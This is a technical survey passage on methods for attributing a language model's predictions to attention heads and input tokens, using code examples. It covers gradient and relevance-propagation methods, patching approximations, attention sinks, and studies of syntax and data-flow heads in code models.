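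The test could be called circular, since removing heads that raise the answer's logit is bound to hurt the answer. Gema and colleagues reply that disabling the heads with the most negative scores did almost no harm, although these heads also contribute to the answer's logit, mainly from the rest of the text. This only partly answers the objection, because their formula also gives a negative score to a head that attends to the fact and lowers the answer's logit, and removing such a head should help. The tests on other tasks are better evidence that the method finds retrieval heads, at least as a group.

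### Effects that pass through later heads

Logit contribution measures only a head's direct effect on the output. In the C function, an early head might copy information about `<` to the position of the `n` that follows it, and a later head might move that information from `n` to the end of the prompt. The early head would then score zero even if the verdict depended on it, because it wrote nothing relevant at the last position.

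Elhage and colleagues found a chain of this kind in a two-layer model. When a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the model can predict B. A head in the first layer records at B's position that the previous token was A. A second-layer "induction head" then uses this record to attend to that position and copies B. The first head is essential, but its own logit contribution doesn't show this because it acts by changing where the second head attends.

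Information can also pass through longer chains of heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a group of eight heads, found by Heimersheim and Janiak, that completes Python docstrings in a four-layer model, with information passing through up to three levels of heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reports that L5H8 and L5H9 in GPT-2 small affect the choice between two names partly through the keys of later heads.

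In a chain, the later head's map may also not show where the information originated. In the C example, the head's contribution would appear on `n`, although the information came from `<`. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, try to correct for this by estimating how much of each position's vector came from each input token. If two positions contribute 10 and 4 to a logit, and one word makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, that word gets $10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$. On sentences where grammar determines which word should matter, the correction helped most when that word was far from the prediction. Their scores combine all heads, so they don't directly give a map for a single head.

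A head can also get credit for output that later layers remove. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer model trained partly on Python. Six heads in layer 2 removed about 90% of L0H2's output, but L0H2 still received a large logit contribution because the score is calculated as if that output remained intact through the final layer. After a prompt that opens a Python class and ends in `def`, L0H2 appeared to support the model's prediction of a double underscore over "get". But its measured contribution stayed the same when the researchers gave the head unrelated text as input, so it could not have been responding to the class definition. They recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching.

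Patching does measure indirect effects, but it needs an extra forward pass for every head and prompt. Gema and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as LOCOS, and they tried it on two models. The two methods shared only two of their top ten heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. On Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS gave high scores to several heads in layer 0 that patching did not flag. Later layers may cancel those heads' output, as in Janiak and colleagues' model, or other heads may compensate when only one changes.

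A correction that takes less compute is the tuned lens, a linear map trained for each layer to predict the model's final output from the residual stream at that point. On Gemma-3-27B, it gave high scores to heads L11H26 and L11H27, which the direct score had missed. Because the map is linear, it still can't capture what the feed-forward layers do with a head's output. Gradient methods can include those layers, but they require a backward pass through the network.

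## Scoring tokens backward from the prediction: gradients and relevance propagation

A backward pass works back from the prediction through the network, calculating how much a small change in each internal number would change the result. Training uses the same calculation, so every deep-learning library can do it. One backward pass from $D$, the logit difference, gives a gradient for every head. Each gradient includes the head's indirect effects through later heads and feed-forward layers, which a logit contribution leaves out.

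### Attention times gradient

The simplest score multiplies each attention weight by its gradient:

$$s_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

Suppose a head gives `<` a weight of 0.1 and the gradient is 5. The score is 0.5, which estimates how much $D$ would fall if that weight dropped to zero.

The chain rule shows how this relates to the logit contribution. A head's output $h_i$ is the sum of $A_{ij} W_O v_j$ over the source tokens, so

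$$s_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(W_O v_j)\cdot g_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial D}{\partial h_i}$$

This is the earlier formula with $g_i$ in place of $u$, the difference between the answers' unembedding vectors. The two scores would match if no later component used the head's output, because $g_i$ would then equal $u$ at the last position (apart from the final normalisation) and zero everywhere else.

In a real model $g_i$ is rarely zero, so every row of the attention matrix can contribute to the head's score. An early head that copies information about `<` to the position of `n` now gets a score in row `n`, column `<`. Adding up the scores in each column gives the values for colouring the token map, and adding up the whole matrix gives the value of the head's cell in the head grid.

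Gradient scores can miss important tokens because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. For example, an attention weight $a$ might affect the output as $F = \min(1, 4a)$. The output rises until the weight reaches 0.25 and then stays at 1. At a weight of 0.5, a small change makes no difference, so the gradient and the score are both 0. Yet removing all attention to that token would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

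Probabilities flatten out in the same way. When a model is 99% sure of one of two answers, a small change in $D$ moves the probability by only about a hundredth as much, which is another reason to explain $D$ rather than the probability.

### Integrating over the attention weights

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, get around this by collecting gradients over a range of weights. They scale all the attention weights in a layer up from zero to their real values and integrate along the way:

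$$\operatorname{Attr}(A_h) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha$$

$A_h$ is one head's attention matrix, $A$ contains the matrices of all the heads in the layer, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. In the example, the gradient is 4 over the first half of the path, where $\alpha a$ is below 0.25, and 0 over the second half, so the integral is 2. Multiplying it by the weight of 0.5 gives 1, the full effect.

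Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\operatorname{Attr}(A_h)_{ij} \approx A_{ij}\cdot\frac{G^{(1)}_{ij} + G^{(2)}_{ij} + \dots + G^{(m)}_{ij}}{m}$$

$G^{(k)}$ is the gradient for this head's weights when every weight in the layer is scaled to $k/m$ of its real value. Hao and colleagues use 20 steps. In the example, 20 steps give 0.9 or 1.0, depending on which gradient the software uses at the corner where the line goes flat. Each layer needs its own path, so a 12-layer model takes 240 gradient calculations. They report about one second for a 128-token input to BERT on a 2017-era GPU.

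In one BERT head they examined, the separator token received a lot of attention but almost no attribution. They also ranked heads by their largest attribution value, averaged over examples, and removed the lowest-ranked ones first. On a task with three possible answers, BERT was still right about 60% of the time with a tenth of its heads left. When they ranked heads by the size of attention times gradient instead, accuracy was about 40%, not far above chance. The two rankings performed comparably when fewer heads were removed.

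A weakness of this method is that the path starts from an attention matrix of zeros, which the model can never produce because the softmax makes each row add up to 1. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) tested several starting points in BERT, integrating over the token vectors that enter each head instead of over attention weights. It checked whether separate scores for attention and feed-forward blocks combined into the score for the whole layer. The starting point for attention mattered most, and the best choice was the vector of the token being updated. For a matched pair, a more natural option is to start from the `<=` program and move gradually to the `<` program.

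### Relevance propagation, step by step

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which researchers introduced for image classifiers in 2015, treats $D$ as a fixed amount of credit. Each layer passes its credit back to the layer below, and the total should stay the same:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = D$$

$R_i$ is the relevance score of one number in the network. In a linear layer, each output $z_j$ is a sum of terms $x_i w_{ij}$, and each input gets credit in proportion to its term:

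$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

If two inputs add 6 and −2 to an output of 4, and that output has a relevance of 2, the inputs get relevances of 3 and −1. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps scores from growing too large when large terms nearly cancel. Without it, terms of 5 and −4.9 would turn a relevance of 1 into scores of 50 and −49.

Bias terms also take some of the credit, which then never reaches the tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing the attribution code by setting all biases to zero and checking that the token scores add up to the logit.

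The activation function in a feed-forward layer passes its relevance straight through. For normalisation, LRP uses the same workaround as the logit contribution.

Attention is harder, because a head multiplies weights by values and both depend on the input. An early version, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP, a 2024 variant that researchers have since applied to vulnerability detectors, divides the relevance equally between the weights and the values. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 6 and the product has a relevance of 3, the weight and the value get 1.5 each.

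The weights' half then has to go back through the softmax. With $Z$ for the scaled scores that enter the softmax, the rule is

$$R_{Z_{ij}} = Z_{ij}\Big(R_{A_{ij}} - A_{ij}\sum_k R_{A_{ik}}\Big)$$

In the small calculation near the start, `{`, `>=` and `len` had scores of 2, 1 and 0, and weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the weight on `>=` has a relevance of 1 and the others have none. The rule gives `>=` a relevance of 0.76 and `{` a relevance of −1.33. The relevance of `{` is negative because a higher score for `{` would draw attention away from `>=`. The total is now about −0.6 instead of 1, so this step doesn't conserve relevance. Arras and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, as if it included a bias term.

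What remains goes to the queries and keys, again in equal halves.

Arras and colleagues prove that ordinary gradients give the same scores as a custom backward pass if the software first marks certain quantities as constants and then multiplies each activation by its gradient. On Llama-3.2-1B, their version of AttnLRP ran about 1.6 times as fast as the specialised AttnLRP software.

### Where to stop for a single head

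To score a head, one stops the backward pass at the head's output and sums the relevance there. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot et al., 2019) did this for translation models, starting from the logit of the top-ranked word. In each layer, a few heads received far more relevance than the rest, and most of these put a large share of their attention on a single token.

The exception was the most relevant head in the first layer. Its largest attention weight usually fell on one of the rarest words in the sentence, but that weight was low on average, so a ranking by peak attention would have missed this head.

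Voita and colleagues then removed heads with a separate method that also retrains the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence. On English to Russian translation, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered BLEU, a standard translation score, by 0.15 points. Heads with a clear role, such as attending to the next word, were the last to be removed. This supports the relevance scores only indirectly, because the remaining heads can adapt during retraining.

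For a token map, the relevance has to go back one step further, from the head's output to the source tokens:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{o_{ip}}\,R_{ip}$$

Here $o_i$ is the head's weighted average of the values at position $i$, and $p$ runs over its entries. The colour of token $j$ is the sum of $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ over all $i$. CP-LRP and AttnLRP agree on this step because AttnLRP's two halves add up to the same amount. The two methods differ in how much relevance reaches the head from the layers above.

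As with logit contributions, this map may colour `n` for information that came from `<`. Continuing the backward pass to the input would fix this, but it would also spread the relevance through all the earlier heads. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) describes a compromise that selects important heads in each layer and masks out the relevance flowing through the others.

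### Attribution patching and RelP

All of these scores divide up the whole of $D$, including the part that has nothing to do with the operator. Attribution patching scores the difference between two programs instead. It approximates activation patching, the usual standard of comparison, without a separate forward pass for each head:

$$\hat{c} = (h^{\text{other}} - h)\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial h}$$

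where $h$ is the head's output on the `<` program and $h^{\text{other}}$ its output on the `<=` program. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for every head in the model. A head that produces the same output for both programs scores zero, however large its logit contribution.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep this formula but replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP, the relevance per unit of activation. They compared both versions with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about John and Mary, in eight models. These are the correlations for four of the models:

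| Model | Feed-forward, attribution patching | Feed-forward, RelP | Attention, attribution patching | Attention, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

RelP's largest improvement, from 0.006 to 0.956, is for feed-forward layers, so it is weak evidence about heads. For attention outputs, plain attribution patching already reached 0.88 or more in six of the eight models. RelP was slightly worse than attribution patching in GPT-2 Small and far better in GPT-2 Large. The attention figures are also not broken down by head.

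Qwen2-7B is the more worrying case because it is the largest of the eight models and the closest in size to the open models that people use for code. A correlation of 0.569 means that RelP accounts for only about a third of the variation in the activation patching results.

### Checking the scores by deleting tokens

A direct way to check a token map is to delete each token on its own and measure how much the prediction changes. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this with BERT on two sets of film reviews. On the shorter reviews, the maps' average correlation with the deletion results was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On the longer ones, it was 0.26 and 0.25 for the two LRP variants and zero for integrated gradients.

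They trace the errors to two sources. One is the rule that splits relevance equally between the two factors in each multiplication. For example, the product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24. If a network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The explanation changes even though the function and the effect of setting any input to zero stay the same.

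The other source is the softmax rule, which extrapolates from the slope at the current scores. When several scores are large and similar, that slope may poorly predict the effect of removing one of the tokens. Skipping the softmax rule in BERT's middle and later layers improved the correlation most.

Low agreement with single deletions doesn't necessarily make a map bad. You et al. also deleted tokens cumulatively, from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two results. A larger gap means a better ranking. On the short reviews, the gap was 0.83 for AttnLRP, 0.79 for CP-LRP, and 0.78 for a ranking based on the single deletions. On the long reviews, the single-deletion ranking did much worse than either LRP variant, probably because long reviews are repetitive. When two words make the same point, deleting only one of them changes little.

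Single deletions are harder to interpret in code. Removing `<` from `if (i < n)` leaves text that doesn't compile, and a model may react to the broken syntax. Replacing `<` with `<=` avoids this problem.

### Checking the scores against grammar

Arras and colleagues used a test that doesn't delete anything. They took about 29,000 sentences in which a model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and explained the logit difference between the two. The verb's subject should matter most, so they counted how often it was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

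| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues' method for tracing contributions back to input tokens, did best on GPT-2, and AttnLRP did best on Llama. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why the ranking differs between the two models, which have mostly similar parts. Gradient times input, which multiplies each token's vector by its gradient, was no better than random on GPT-2 Small.

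They also tested whether the sign of a score separates the subject from the other words. The decomposition methods did worse than random scores because they often gave positive relevance to other words too. A faintly positive score in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the token matters. These results all combine the heads, so a method that finds the right word could still attribute the prediction to the wrong head.

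### Learning from deletions

Deletions can also serve as training data. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* describes AT2, which scores token $j$ by a weighted sum of the attention it receives from every head:

$$\tau_j = \sum_{\text{heads } h} \theta_h\, \bar{A}^{(h)}_j$$

$\bar{A}^{(h)}_j$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to token $j$, averaged over the tokens of the model's answer. The researchers fitted the coefficients $\theta_h$ on 2,000 training examples. For each example, they made 32 random maskings, hiding each token with probability 1/2, and recorded how likely the model was to give the same answer. They fitted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the visible tokens tracked that probability.

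The training takes about 64,000 forward passes, after which scoring a new text takes less than half as long as a single forward pass. The evaluation measured how much the answer's probability fell when the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences were removed, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random deletions. AT2 beat both average attention and gradient size. Coefficients from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those from the task at hand, though none of the tasks was about code.

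The coefficients form a kind of head grid, in which a large $\theta_h$ means only that the tokens a head attends to tend to matter. The head itself may do very little with them. If two heads attend to the same tokens, training can assign the larger coefficient to either one, so the grid isn't a reliable ranking of heads.

### Learning which heads to keep

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a ranking of heads and feed-forward layers from their effect on the prediction. Each training step draws a random number $k$ and runs the model with roughly the top $k$ components working normally and the rest blended towards their outputs on a paired prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's original answer. Because $k$ varies, the ranking has to work for both small and large selections.

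They compared it with other methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of a model and a task, including arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and the John and Mary sentences. The test keeps a growing share of the top-ranked components, replaces the rest, and measures how much of the logit difference returns. A score of about 0.25 is what a random ranking gets. These are the averages on the validation data when each head or feed-forward layer counts as one component:

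| Method | Logit difference recovered | Small selections that keep the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |

Scores in the first column can exceed 1 because replacing components that normally lower the logit difference raises it above its normal level. The second column measures only whether the right answer still has the higher logit, regardless of the margin, and gives more weight to small selections. Integrated gradients nearly matched the new method on that measure.

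RelP's score seems inconsistent with the high correlations in its own paper. One reason may be that Arora and colleagues treated the attention weights as constants, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, no longer treating them as constants raised RelP's score from 0.25 to 1.41. That fits the earlier finding that some of this model's heads work through the keys of later heads, since holding attention weights constant excludes those effects. But the same change made no difference on a small Qwen model, and on Llama-3.1-8B it lowered the score from 1.11 to 0.41.

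Holding attention weights constant helped when You et al. scored tokens in BERT, but gave mixed results when Arora et al. ranked components in decoders. For a code model, it seems sensible to run the method both with and without constant weights, and to distrust a head that ranks highly in only one version.

The weaker gradient methods differed from Matryoshka attribution mainly on feed-forward layers, and much less on heads. Someone who only wants to rank heads may therefore get a similar ranking from a method that needs less compute, at least on short prompts with single-token answers like these.

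Matryoshka scores don't add up to $D$ or to any other fixed total, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the ranking unchanged. This is less of a drawback than it sounds. Arora and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and others that methods whose scores add up to the change in output, and which treat each function in a sum separately, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes.

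The table below compares the methods on cost and known problems. "Conservation" refers to whether the scores add up to the quantity they explain.

| Method | Passes needed | Sign | Conservation | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention times gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes, unless one takes absolute values | No | Gives zero where the output has flattened out |
| Self-attention attribution | About 20 forward and backward per layer | Yes | Within each layer, approximately | Starts from an attention pattern the model cannot produce |
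| CP-LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Yes, apart from biases | Misses effects on where later heads attend |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Not through the softmax or biases | Depends on the order of multiplication; weak match with single deletions in BERT |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | Yes | No | Unreliable for feed-forward layers and in some larger models |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Not for the difference between programs | Weak on Qwen2-7B; sensitive to the attention rule |
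| AT2 | About 64,000 forward for training, then less than the cost of 1 | Yes | No | Coefficients don't show what a head itself contributes |
| Matryoshka attribution | About 500 forward and backward for training | Ranking only | No | Needs many prompt pairs; the basic version gives no token map |

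## Reading one head's map over source code

Every token map has a darkest token, and a programmer can usually think of a reason why that token should matter. So it helps to clean up the map and compare it with others before interpreting it. The steps below work for attention weights, logit contributions and relevance scores, except where noted.

### Setting attention sinks aside

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that the first token is a natural place for a decoder head's surplus attention, because every later token can attend to it and no other token changes its vector. Sinks also occur at later positions. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examines all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 stretches of 2,048 tokens. It counts four kinds of token as sinks: the beginning-of-text marker, tokens in the first 64 positions, newlines, and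 any token that receives more than 5% of a stretch's attention. Together these received 60% of all attention.

Newlines matter here because source code is full of them. If a head attends strongly to the newline after `return a[i];`, it may be collecting information about the whole line, or it may be doing nothing. The rule that discards the first 64 positions suits long documents better than short functions. The worked example is shorter than 64 positions, so the rule would discard the whole program if it came first in the prompt.

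The strength of the sink varies a lot between heads. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *Surgery* (2026) finds a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each head by the average weight that the first token receives from all $T$ tokens:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_h(t,1)$$

Heads with high scores consistently had little effect when ablated. For a verdict, though, the last row of the attention matrix needs to be checked separately, because a head could give the first token nearly all its attention at most positions and still attend to the bounds check from the last position.

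The simplest treatment is to leave the sinks uncoloured and print their share of the attention next to the map. Researchers disagree about whether this loses information. In Mistral-7B, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than switching the head off, at least in the layers tested. This suggests that attending to the sink lets the head add very little. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews research that takes a similar view, but also cites recent work arguing that sinks carry information about the whole input and affect the output. A quick way to check a sink's direct effect is to look at its logit contribution, which was close to zero in the invented example earlier.

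### Merging split tokens and fixing the colours

Suppose the tokeniser splits the variable `buffer_len` into three tokens, with logit contributions of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06. These sum to 0.36 and average 0.12. The sum is the better value for the whole name because the merged map still adds up to the head's value in the head grid. Averaging also makes long names look unimportant.

When several pieces of a name receive attention, one adds their attention weights. When the name's own representation is being updated, one averages the rows of its pieces, so that the merged row still adds up to 1. Sums over whole lines are biased toward long lines, which can collect a high total from many tiny scores.

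Plotting software usually gives the darkest shade to the largest value in each figure, so a head whose largest contribution is 0.004 looks as strong as one whose largest is 0.4. Using one colour scale for all the heads and programs in a comparison avoids this, though it may leave many maps almost blank.

The scale should also have a neutral colour at zero and different colours for positive and negative scores. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit difference through `<` and subtracts 0.5 through `return`, its total contribution is zero, but a map that hides negative values would make the head appear to strongly support "No".

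### Subtracting the matched program's map

The next step is to make the same map for the program with `i <= n` and subtract it. The table uses the example head from earlier, again with invented logit contributions.

| Source token | `i < n` | `i <= n` | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 |
| The operator | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| `n` after the operator | 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.35 |
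| Everything else | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.427 | 0.047 | 0.38 |

In the map of the safe program, `<` is by far the darkest token. But the head takes almost as much from `<=`, so that part of its output hardly depends on whether the check is correct. Nearly all the difference in its output comes from `n`, where an earlier head may have stored information about the operator. Someone who saw only the first map would probably have concluded that this head detects `<`.

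### What would a head score by position alone?

Claims about heads often take the form "70% of this head's attention follows the syntax tree". Such a number means little without a base rate, because neighbouring tokens in a program tend to be related anyway.

The line `if (i < n) return a[i];` shows how large the effect can be. C's rules split it into 12 tokens, which form 11 neighbouring pairs. In a typical syntax tree, five of these pairs have the same parent: `i` and `<`, `<` and `n`, and the three pairs inside `a[i]`. A head that always attends to the previous token would therefore match the tree 45% of the time without responding to the code. Leaving out neighbours doesn't fully solve the problem, because a head that always attends two tokens back would still match for three of the ten pairs, or 30%.

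Real heads attend heavily to nearby tokens. In Mistral-7B, about half of the attention that didn't go to sinks went to the token itself, the eight tokens before it and two further local bands. The heads also mixed several operations. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* sorts attention into twelve kinds of operation, and the median head's main operation accounted for less than a quarter of its non-sink attention. A label such as "bracket head" may therefore describe only a small part of what a head does.

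The right base rate depends on the claim. For a claim about syntax, it could be the best score a head would get by always attending to the token at one fixed offset. For a claim about overlap with a set of important tokens, it could be the score of a random set of the same size.

### Syntax trees in CodeBERT-type models

In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) compared attention with syntax trees in CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a variant also trained on data flow. On 5,000 code snippets, they used the same-parent test and 0.3 cut-off that Saad and Sharma later used. The best heads were L11H1 in CodeBERT, at 67.25%, and L12H9 in GraphCodeBERT, at 59%.

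They excluded neighbouring tokens and the special tokens that often act as sinks. They also measured how much each head's attention changes from one program to another:

$$\text{variability} = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} |\alpha_{ij}(c) - \bar\alpha_{ij}|}{2\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}(c)}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}(c)$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in program $c$, and $\bar\alpha_{ij}$ is its average over all programs. A head with the same pattern for every program scores 0, and one that attends to different positions in each program scores close to 1. L11H1 was among the content-dependent heads, so a fixed offset probably doesn't explain its score. However, the measure used only the first ten tokens of each program, and Wan and colleagues don't say what a head that always attends two or three tokens back would have scored.

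In another test, with clearer baselines, they split each program repeatedly at the point where neighbouring tokens differed most, then compared the resulting tree with the program's real syntax tree. Trees built from the attention of L8H10 in GraphCodeBERT had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 51.3%. Trees that always branch to the right scored 26.4% and random trees 16.9%. This is fairly good evidence that the head's attention contains information about syntax. Both tests used attention weights and neither ablated a head, so they don't show that the models need these heads.

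In *What does Transformer learn about source code?*, Zhang, Li and Jin (2022) looked for particular relations in CodeBERT's last layer after training it to summarise Python functions. They took the highest attention weight that any head gave to each pair of tokens, kept the strongest connections that form a tree, and noted which head each came from. In 1,000 functions, they found 1,826 connections between two occurrences of `self`, mostly from heads 1, 6 and 10. Another 122, mostly from heads 10 and 12, connected `def` with `return`.

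The `self` result could come from heads that match identical words, which they can do without tracking data flow. The `def` and `return` result is more interesting because the words differ, and CodeBERT had only 9 such connections before the extra training. These scores came from attention alone, with no ablation.

### Control and data dependence

*Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) moved from syntax to how programs run. In the worked example, `return a[i]` has a control dependence on `i < n` because the comparison decides whether the return runs. A data dependence connects a value to the place where the program uses it, and control flow connects statements that can run one after the other. For each head, Ma, Liu and colleagues tested whether tokens with one of these relations received significantly more attention than tokens without it.

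The table shows how many heads passed for four of the models. The first number in each cell is for Java and the second for C and C++.

| Model | Heads | Control dependence | Control flow | Data dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 144 | 65 / 93 | 129 / 141 | 133 / 115 |
| CodeT5+ encoder | 384 | 199 / 252 | 315 / 319 | 247 / 208 |
| StarCoder | 1,920 | 0 / 0 | 1,372 / 1,844 | 1,253 / 1,892 |
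| CodeLlama-7B | 1,024 | 0 / 0 | 423 / 830 | 100 / 977 |

(The paper gives CodeLlama 960 heads, but its own count of 977 is higher than that. The standard 7B model has 1,024.)

Passing the control-flow test does not identify a head as a specialist, because 141 of 144 heads pass it. Statements that run consecutively are usually also adjacent in the source code, so attending to nearby tokens may be enough to pass.

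The same problem affects the finding that models share these heads across languages. Of the 100 CodeLlama heads that passed for data dependence in Java, 81 also passed in C and C++. But 95% of all the model's heads passed in C and C++, so about 95 of 100 heads picked at random would have passed. CodeBERT's result for control dependence is more convincing, because 63 of its 65 Java heads also passed in C and C++, compared with about 42 expected by chance.

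The zeros for StarCoder and CodeLlama are notable because both are decoders, like most current models. Ma and colleagues suggest that decoders give more attention to recent tokens and to other information. A decoder also can't attend forward from a condition to the code it controls. The test covered only attention within the program, so a head could still attend to a bounds check when the model gives its verdict. This study, too, used attention weights and did not ablate any heads.

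### Overlap with bug-relevant tokens

In *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*, Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023) trained four models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5, to detect vulnerabilities and tested whether the models' heads attend to code that can cause bugs. They listed operations that can go wrong in C, such as array indexing, pointer access, arithmetic, and calls to `malloc` or `strcpy`. For each program with $k$ tokens in such operations, they took the $k$ tokens involved in a head's strongest attention, then divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one.

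Most heads had an overlap of 20% to 30%. Some were near 15%, and a few reached 40% on the BigVul dataset and 50% on D2A, another set of C functions. An overlap of 50% means two-thirds of the head's chosen tokens were on the list.

This overlap is less impressive if the listed tokens are common. If they make up a third of a program, about a third of $k$ randomly chosen tokens would be on the list, giving an overlap of 20%. The vulnerable functions contained 86 to 146 listed items on average, depending on the dataset, and the models read at most 512 tokens of each function, so the typical head may be close to chance. The heads with 40% to 50% overlap probably aren't, unless they attend to punctuation or pointers for some other reason.

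The list also leaves out comparisons. In the worked example, it includes `a[i]` but not `i < n`, so a head that attended only to the bounds check would score zero. The listed items also appear in safe code. Overlap was much lower, with medians below 7%, for the statement sequences that a program-analysis tool had reported as leading to a bug.

Steenhoek and colleagues copied the listed operations to the start of each program and retrained the models, but they ablated no heads. The overlap between attention and the listed code rose for every model and dataset, partly because the copies counted as relevant. Detection improved in 11 of 16 cases, so higher overlap did not always come with better detection. On the Devign dataset, CodeBERT's F1 score fell from 56.9 to 53.5 even though its overlap rose.

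### Patterns from millions of maps

Nobody can inspect every head on thousands of programs by hand, so Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* by treating attention maps as images. They trained a vision model to fill in hidden parts of 72 million maps, taken from StarCoder2, a family of open code models, while it completed Java code. They then used the vision model's internal representation to group similar maps for each head.

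The heatmaps show attention weights on a logarithmic scale because a few tokens with very high attention otherwise dominated the images. This makes weak patterns visible, but it also makes the difference between weights such as 0.01 and 0.1 look smaller than it is. The scale therefore helps with finding shapes in the map but not with judging how much a token matters.

Some maps had familiar diagonal or vertical lines, while others had square blocks that the researchers hadn't seen described before. When they fed the models random tokens as a baseline, a diagonal pattern similar to one from real code still appeared, but the squares did not. The squares may therefore reflect something in the code, though the study doesn't establish what.

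A classifier also predicted whether a completion was correct, using the group that each head's map fell into. On samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect completions, it was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. It did best at predicting whether the model had ended a line correctly.

Katzy and colleagues switched heads off, which the earlier studies had not done. They zeroed groups of heads that had been most useful to the classifier, then tested the model on 1,000 completions it had originally got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. For line endings in the 15-billion-parameter model, zeroing a small group produced a net gain of 271 correct answers, or 13.6% of the sample. The gain in ordinary use could be much smaller, because half the sample was known mistakes. Zeroing hundreds of these heads eventually made every correct answer wrong, whereas zeroing random heads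 caused a gradual decline. The selected heads matter as groups, but the experiment doesn't show what any one of them does.

### Attention to code and to instructions

A coarser map divides the prompt into two parts, code and instructions. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) measured each head's attention to the code minus its attention to the instructions in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The model had to predict what Java programs would do, both before and after obfuscation, which makes code harder to read without changing its behaviour.

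For each head, they divided the average change in this score by its standard deviation and plotted the results as a head grid. When the model answered correctly, many heads in the last four layers attended more to code after obfuscation. This pattern was largely absent when the model answered incorrectly.

Some of the change could come from prompt length. With 100 tokens of instructions and 200 of code, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.33. If obfuscation lengthens the code to 400 tokens, the same head scores 0.60. Length is less likely to explain the contrast between correct and incorrect answers, but the two sets of answers may involve different programs. A fair comparison would subtract from each prompt's score the score that evenly spread attention would give.

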